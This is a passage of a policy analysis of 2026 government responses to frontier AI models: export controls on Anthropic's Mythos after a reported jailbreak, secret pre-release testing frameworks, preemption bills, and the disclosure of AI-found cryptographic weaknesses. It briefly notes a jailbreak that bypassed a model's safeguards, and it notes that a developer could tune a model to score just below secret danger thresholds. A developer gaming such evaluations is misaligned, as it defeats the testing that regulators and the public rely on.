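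Publication may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic had said repeatedly for two months that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for general release, so a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on one was bound to alarm officials. Its warning at the launch of Fable that narrow jailbreaks probably could not be prevented didn't help either, and the government ordered the models withdrawn from foreigners when one was found. But Anthropic had also been talking to American security agencies since April, so officials would have known how capable the model was without the public warnings. Those warnings probably added some political pressure to a decision that rested mainly on access.

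### Requests to OpenAI and about British testers

On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Mayer Brown quotes the company, without naming it, as calling this a "short-term step" toward a broader release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company didn't consider the process quite optimal.

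That request came after OpenAI privately previewed the model's capabilities to the government, and no public document appears to have prompted it. This is a different version of the claim under test, in which openness toward the home government, rather than toward the world, gave officials the chance to ask for limits. A company that expects such requests might show officials its models later, which would leave its own government less well informed without affecting a rival.

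In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Politico reported the request on September 24, citing a senior official and a person familiar with the matter, and Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed the report the next day. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

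Britain was an unlikely target if the concern was espionage, because it is one of America's closest intelligence allies and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The reported reason makes more sense as a concern about who tests the model first, because anyone with early access to a model that is strong at cyberattacks can find flaws in software that the American government also uses.

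A hold on outside testing can change a system card even if nobody asks the company to edit it. If the British testers start late, their results may not be ready for the card, and readers would then lose the evidence that depends least on the developer. That apparently did not happen with Mythos 5.2 in November, because the British institute had tested the model. The White House may have finished its own review in time or dropped the request.

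### The government's own tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

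Participation is voluntary, and under one clause the section cannot be read as creating a mandatory license. But participation looks less voluntary given Kessler's testimony to Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the order's procedure.

The order doesn't mention system cards, but its review period can delay what the public learns about new models. If the best internal models are two to four months ahead of the public ones, and a company starts the government's 30-day review only after finishing its own tests, the gap grows to three to five months and foreign readers learn of each model a month later. If the company and the government test at the same time, the review need not add any delay.

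Agencies finished the framework for these reviews by August 1 but didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the White House would not disclose the framework's contents even though the framework itself was unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still undisclosed in September. That month, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for its release in a letter described by Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

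Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to federal records unless an exemption applies, and it sued on September 1. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index of records that the government sent on October 30. It lists 30 records totaling 60 pages:

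| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have a model before release | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, commercial confidentiality |

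The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. This doesn't fit the August account. Either officials classified all or part of the document after Constantin's report, or the earlier description was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions and thresholds secret. A developer who knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it, and a rival government would learn which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. But disclosing thresholds is also one way a state can reassure a rival while revealing little else, and classifying them gives that up. A broad description of the thresholds could provide that reassurance while the test questions stayed secret.

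This secrecy doesn't look like a response to what companies publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. American officials were testing models in private before Mythos existed. The tests now matter more because they influence who gets a new model first.

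An agreement signed at the White House on September 29 also keeps safety information inside companies. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI promised stronger internal controls and independent audits. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the auditors' findings go to a committee of each company's board. An audit could produce better evidence about safety than a system card, but a foreign government would see that evidence only if the company chose to publish it.

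### China and open weights

Releasing weights is the kind of openness most likely to provoke a restriction, because a developer can't take them back. In July, Shen (2026) described Beijing as weighing the security risks of open-weight models against an innovation strategy that relies on them. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had just become the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three worldwide on leading benchmarks. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, said that as such models approach the abilities of Mythos, China might find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

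That is an outside researcher's expectation. Accounts of Chinese officials meeting Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting access to their models are closer to evidence of a policy, but they describe only discussions. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so any limits in place by then did not stop a leading Chinese company from releasing a leading model.

Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from the training data also shows how a company can avoid a ban. The Chinese government might prefer this approach, since foreign developers could keep building on Chinese models while the most dangerous abilities stayed in China. But Moonshot may have acted for its own reasons, and no public evidence links its decision to the government.

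In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it a burden on American companies, according to Just Security. Thirteen months later the department imposed a stricter control on two Anthropic models, this time in response to a specific problem with a model already in use.

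### Why pressure on publications would be hard to see

Companies kept publishing after the June controls, so if the administration wanted them to stop describing dangerous abilities, it did not succeed. Anthropic publicly criticized the letter on the day it arrived. OpenAI released a system card for GPT-6 Astra in September, describing the model's cyberattack abilities as Critical, and Anthropic published one for Mythos 5.2 in November.

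Governments may have targeted access to models partly for legal reasons. American export rules generally do not apply to information that is already public, and a government attempt to stop a company from publishing its own test results would face a First Amendment challenge. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The two reporters add that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A written report about a model has a clearer claim to that protection than a customer's use of the model does.

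Officials who wanted a shorter system card would therefore be more likely to ask than to order, and a request would be hard for outsiders to detect. The public learned of the June letter because a product disappeared overnight. If a company cut two pages from a card before publishing it, its customers would not notice, and a company that has promised to cooperate with the Commerce Department would have little reason to complain. If one such request in ten became public, there would be a 73% chance (0.9^3) that three requests all stayed hidden, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that there has been none.

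The June controls may also have made companies more cautious without the government asking them to be. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick writing that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A company that depends on such an understanding might soften an alarming passage in a card before any official reads it.

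Commercial secrecy can look much like government restriction from outside. The leading American laboratories had a business reason to stop disclosing the size of their largest models, since secrecy protected their advantage over competitors. A company might also drop a test because its models now pass it every time, or publish less because a long model card is expensive to write. The staged launch of GPT-5.6 could also have suited a company short of chips, though Altman's complaint suggests that OpenAI would have preferred a wider release.

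A company's omissions offer some clues about its reasons. A company worried about competitors will mainly hide its architecture, training methods and computing power. A security agency would care more about cyberattack and weapons results, and about specific flaws that the model found. If several competing companies dropped the same kind of result within a few weeks, a government request would become a better explanation, because competitors seldom make the same change to their cards at the same time by chance. These clues don't help when both motives apply. For example, either a rival laboratory or a foreign government could have used the research advances that Anthropic left out of the Mythos Preview card.

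Governments can also cite a company's commercial secrets to justify withholding information. The administration withheld the 28 messages about early access partly because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. A foreign reader can't tell from this whether the administration is protecting its own choices or the companies are protecting their customers.

### Federal bills that would override state laws

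A federal law that overrides, or preempts, California's SB 53 could shrink the public record more than any request to a single company, because SB 53 is the reason large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. In its published case for preemption, the White House emphasizes uniformity, arguing that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, as quoted by Biometric Update. It wants one national standard with light burdens, but would let states enforce general laws against fraud or to protect children and consumers.

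Its mention of national security is about whether states or the federal government should regulate AI, and doesn't imply that companies should publish less. A company subject to laws in California, New York and perhaps Illinois, where legislators recently passed a bill, has an ordinary reason to want a single set of rules. Still, whatever the motive, preemption without a federal replacement would cut mandatory disclosure, and companies could then choose whether to keep publishing system cards.

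The main congressional proposals would replace state disclosure duties with federal ones. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls the draft's section on frontier models the most important one for many developers. The Congressional Research Service says that section covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing.

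On July 23, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require model cards and risk-management frameworks, with duties that increase with the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier models. A foreign analyst would probably lose little information if the bill passed, because federal law would require developers to publish much of what SB 53 already makes public.

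The FRONTIER Act also responds to the problem the June letter exposed. It would give a cabinet secretary emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the developer could request a quick hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order, and each violation could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model over such a risk only through this process, but Lutnick's letter relied on export law and the danger of foreign military use. A future secretary could argue that the bill leaves those grounds available and send another private letter.

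The Institute for Law & AI calls the broader draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposes passing the draft as written. It favors a similar bill that overrides fewer state laws and gives federal authorities somewhat stronger powers.

The November elections leave the FRONTIER Act little time to pass. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on the day it was introduced, and it was still pending there in September. If it has not passed when a new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it to a House with different members. Until a preempting law passes, SB 53 stays in force and New York's law takes effect on January 1.

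### Should governments guard frontier models like strategic assets?

On June 30, the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. There is a serious argument behind the comparison, because a model that finds unknown flaws in common software helps both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to fix them all. If American defenders use the model first, they can fix some of the flaws before foreign intelligence services learn of them. The official quoted by Axios wanted the models locked down only until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

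The value of such a head start depends on its length. If defenders with the model fix a tenth of the remaining serious flaws each week, they will have fixed about 24% of the original flaws after 18 days and about 90% after five months. By one American developer's assessment, an open Chinese model took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyberattack programs. A restriction can therefore give defenders valuable time, but it loses its purpose once a rival has a comparable model. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide here because, unlike open models, they can't be downloaded.

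The June controls were also a bad way to get the head start. They took Mythos 5 away from American defenders for two weeks. Anthropic said the reported jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If so, the controls kept little from attackers. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care whether they are allowed to export something. The government's exemption for operators of critical infrastructure suggests that it also came to see that the controls hurt defenders.

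After the export controls, some foreign governments began to doubt that they could depend on American AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to build its own systems. The controls also interrupted Anthropic's talks with the EU's cybersecurity agency about access to Mythos. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argued that the sudden withdrawal made the administration's program for promoting AI exports irrelevant. If allies buy fewer American models as a result, Washington will have less influence over how they use AI.

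Domestic critics object most to how the government makes these decisions. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers may have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. He adds that the administration has a record of retaliating against companies that displease it, which makes secret rules harder to trust. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly make policy in private letters to individual companies.

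Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. That is a stronger position than opposing all restrictions. A short delay while defenders fix their systems is easy to justify, and so is secrecy about test questions that would help an attacker. Secrecy is harder to justify for the draft order that discusses the government's legal authority. Publishing its legal reasoning would not help anyone break into a network, and without that reasoning a company that receives the next letter can't easily judge whether it has to obey.

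## Publishing a risk finding while withholding the method

A company that discovers something dangerous can publish the finding and withhold the details an attacker would need. California's SB 53 allows this in the documents it requires developers to publish. Developers may cut whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as the reason for the cut allows, and keep the full text for five years.

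The developer makes the first judgment about which cuts are necessary, and the clause doesn't require it to show anyone the full text. California's attorney general could presumably demand the text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect an improper cut. An employee might provide one, since the act protects certain employees who report violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. Other readers have only the developer's description of the cut, which the developer may keep vague if more detail would reveal the secret.

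Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, notes that the clause covers only published documents, so a developer presumably can't redact what it files with the state. It is also unclear how much redaction counts as necessary. A company risks a penalty if it redacts too much, but may breach a confidentiality agreement with a business partner if it redacts too little. Since the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and a leaked secret could cost far more, a cautious lawyer will usually advise redacting more. Outside reviewers, such as those Anthropic consulted about the redactions in its Mythos Preview risk report, can argue for redacting less.

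### From full publication to delay

The most open choice is to publish a finding with its method. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) does this for two attacks that Anthropic researchers developed with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Foreign governments learned what the model could do and how the attacks worked, but neither attack affected any system in use.

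Full publication also lets outsiders check the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can test whether the code recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speedup. A machine-checked proof can help verify it, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem is the intended one.

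A company can publish its conclusion without the method. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattack, it initially limited the model's strongest cyberattack abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A rival still learns that the ability exists, which can be valuable in itself. A laboratory may not fund research that it gives a 2% chance of success, but it may well do so once a competitor has succeeded.

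The rival may doubt the finding, and some findings are easier than others to prove without revealing the method. A company that can forge signatures could let a skeptic choose a public key, then forge a signature that matches it. It can't demonstrate an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still needs too much computing power to run.

The third choice is to give the full version to a regulator or outside reviewers. Anthropic did this in November with research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main new encryption standards. *When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how the company shared its results privately with several cryptographers. *Nature* then ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and a website appeared for a Cryptography Incident Review Group, with a list of eminent members and a promise of a statement. Many people took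 the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

When Anthropic published the work on November 30, the group found that the attack would take more computation than known attacks. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin joked that it would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. A rival watching the reviewers would have badly overestimated the finding.

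A company can also delay publication until someone has fixed the weakness. This works well for a flaw in one vendor's software, because a rival may learn nothing until the vendor releases the fix and the rival can compare the old and new versions. But if the weakness is in the mathematics of encryption, delay works badly, because millions of organizations have to replace their systems and few will hurry without being told why. Delay also can't protect messages that a foreign service has already recorded and plans to decrypt later.

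Whichever choice a company makes, a visible cut is itself evidence. Suppose a company removes its cyberattack results nine times in ten when they are alarming and one time in ten when they are not, and a rival starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that they are alarming. Seeing a cut raises that to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%.

If a company cuts the same passage from every report, the rival's estimate stays at 30%, but other readers never see results of that kind. The stated reason for a cut can also reveal information. Citing trade secrets in a chapter on training suggests a commercial technique, and citing national security in a chapter on hacking suggests something an intelligence service would want.

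### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a finding that they could neither publish in full nor keep secret until everyone was safe. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told American officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private talks began in the summer, and the secret held for months.

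The first announcement came from the NSA, which on December 2 told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies without describing them. The same day, Anthropic, OpenAI and six other technology companies supported a faster switch in their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), without giving a reason.

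Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a statement of their own that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

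SB 53 probably did not require any of this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that humans supervise, and people would have to exploit these weaknesses. The redaction clause did not apply to the statement, and the companies did not have to explain to anyone what they had left out.

A foreign government could still learn a fair amount from the statement:

| What the companies wrote | What a rival can infer | Confidence |
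|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics | Updating software won't help if it keeps the same algorithm | High |
| The post-quantum standards are unaffected | The targets are among the older public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves | Fairly high |
| Two laboratories found weaknesses separately | A third laboratory with a similar model could probably find some too | Moderate |
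| The models were unreleased | Tests of public models may understate what American companies can do | High |
| Their own systems will switch by mid-2027, years ahead of plan | They no longer count on the old methods staying safe for several years | Moderate |

The faster switch is more convincing than the statement's wording, because replacing encryption throughout a large company is expensive and disruptive. It also suggests a limit to the companies' alarm, since a company that expected attacks within weeks would be unlikely to give itself until June, although critical systems are to move earlier. But the date is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because the companies were also urging everyone else to hurry and could not easily be slow themselves.

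### How readers filled the gaps

The NSA's advisory revealed more than the companies' statement did. Most secure web connections have relied on elliptic curves, which let two computers agree on a secret key. The number in a curve's name, such as P-256 or P-384, is its size in bits. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) worked out the likely target on the day the advisory appeared.

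The NSA had told operators to look for a list of unapproved methods, including all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521 in two common uses. That covers P-256 without naming it. The list also includes pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits. The advisory accepts P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits as stopgaps. That leaves the 256-bit curves under suspicion, and Valsorda concluded that they were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA reported no leap in quantum hardware.

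The size of the curves suggests how strong the attack is. The best publicly known general attack takes about 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve and 2^192 on P-384. If a new method cut both exponents by a third, the 256-bit curve would take about 2^85 steps, perhaps within reach of a very rich attacker, and P-384 would take 2^128, as many as the 256-bit curve takes now. This fits Bellovin's view that the attack is only about good enough to threaten some curves. He also thinks the continued approval of RSA suggests no progress on factoring large numbers.

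*NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP* (orthonormal, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the advisory as strong evidence that AI has shown factoring or elliptic curves to be solvable in polynomial time, which would eventually make the larger keys insecure too. The NSA's acceptance of those keys is only weak evidence against this reading, because it accepts them as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet.

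Remarks by insiders made the picture less clear. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in cryptographers' technical sense of the word. Intelligence services employ cryptographers who can reason as Valsorda did, so a cautious official in Washington should assume that rivals suspected the 256-bit curves within a day.

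Journalists also recovered part of the timeline the companies had withheld. On December 6, Reuters cited sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-driven cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had stopped in October and Google, in effect, in November. The companies' statement doesn't mention the pause. 杨 (2026) relayed the Reuters report to Chinese readers the next morning in *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*. A reader can infer from the dates that Anthropic had found something worrying by October at the latest.

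Combining documents can also expose a state secret. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, compares the advisory with the NSA's 2015 list of approved algorithms. That list had already dropped P-256, and the algorithms on it remain acceptable for now. Wang suspects that the NSA knew of the weakness all along and exploited it. The evidence is thin, because any improved attack will make an earlier preference for larger keys look like foreknowledge, and the NSA had begun to express public concern about quantum computers that year. Still, each document seemed harmless when the NSA released it, and together they gave foreign governments a reason to ask which encrypted messages the agency had been reading.

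### Too much secrecy or too little

Withholding too much detail leaves the public with a warning it can't act on. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, the federal institute in charge of civilian encryption standards, named no algorithms and that, as he understands it, the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy. He fears that a rushed overhaul would cost more than a planned one and take important systems down. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) collects some early reactions, including a report that coins in four bitcoin wallets untouched since the network's first year were moved within hours of the warning.

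Withholding the method harms some people more than others. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises ordinary users to keep their software up to date, which they can do without knowing the method. But an engineer with a thousand systems and a small budget needs to know which algorithm is weakest in order to replace it first.

Even a short description can give the method away if it includes too much. If the companies had named the branch of mathematics that made the attack possible, a foreign laboratory could have started using its own models to explore it the same day. Naming the affected algorithms would have helped a rival far less, at least once Valsorda had published his reasoning. It would have confirmed a strong suspicion for the rival, but also for engineers everywhere, who could have used that knowledge to set priorities. By December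 5, the companies could still easily defend withholding the method, but they had little reason to withhold the names unless the weaknesses extended beyond the curves that outsiders already suspected.

The companies may soon have less say in these decisions. According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and send all major code-breaking discoveries to the agency for review first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them. Unlike the June export controls, which restricted who could use a model, these rules would apply to the research itself. As far as anyone has reported, the companies' private disclosures to the government prompted them.

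Soghoian told Reuters that the plan would fail because nobody can monopolize mathematical discoveries. The report cites an estimate that Chinese models are 90 days behind. If that is right, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months has used up most of its lead in this field, though other estimates put the gap at seven or eight months. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry instead that China could steal the work from American companies, and a pause reduces the amount of work there is to steal.

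The NSA would also be an awkward sole reviewer because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it. Soghoian argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws already favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice research could do that job, if the rules let the foreigners among them see the results.
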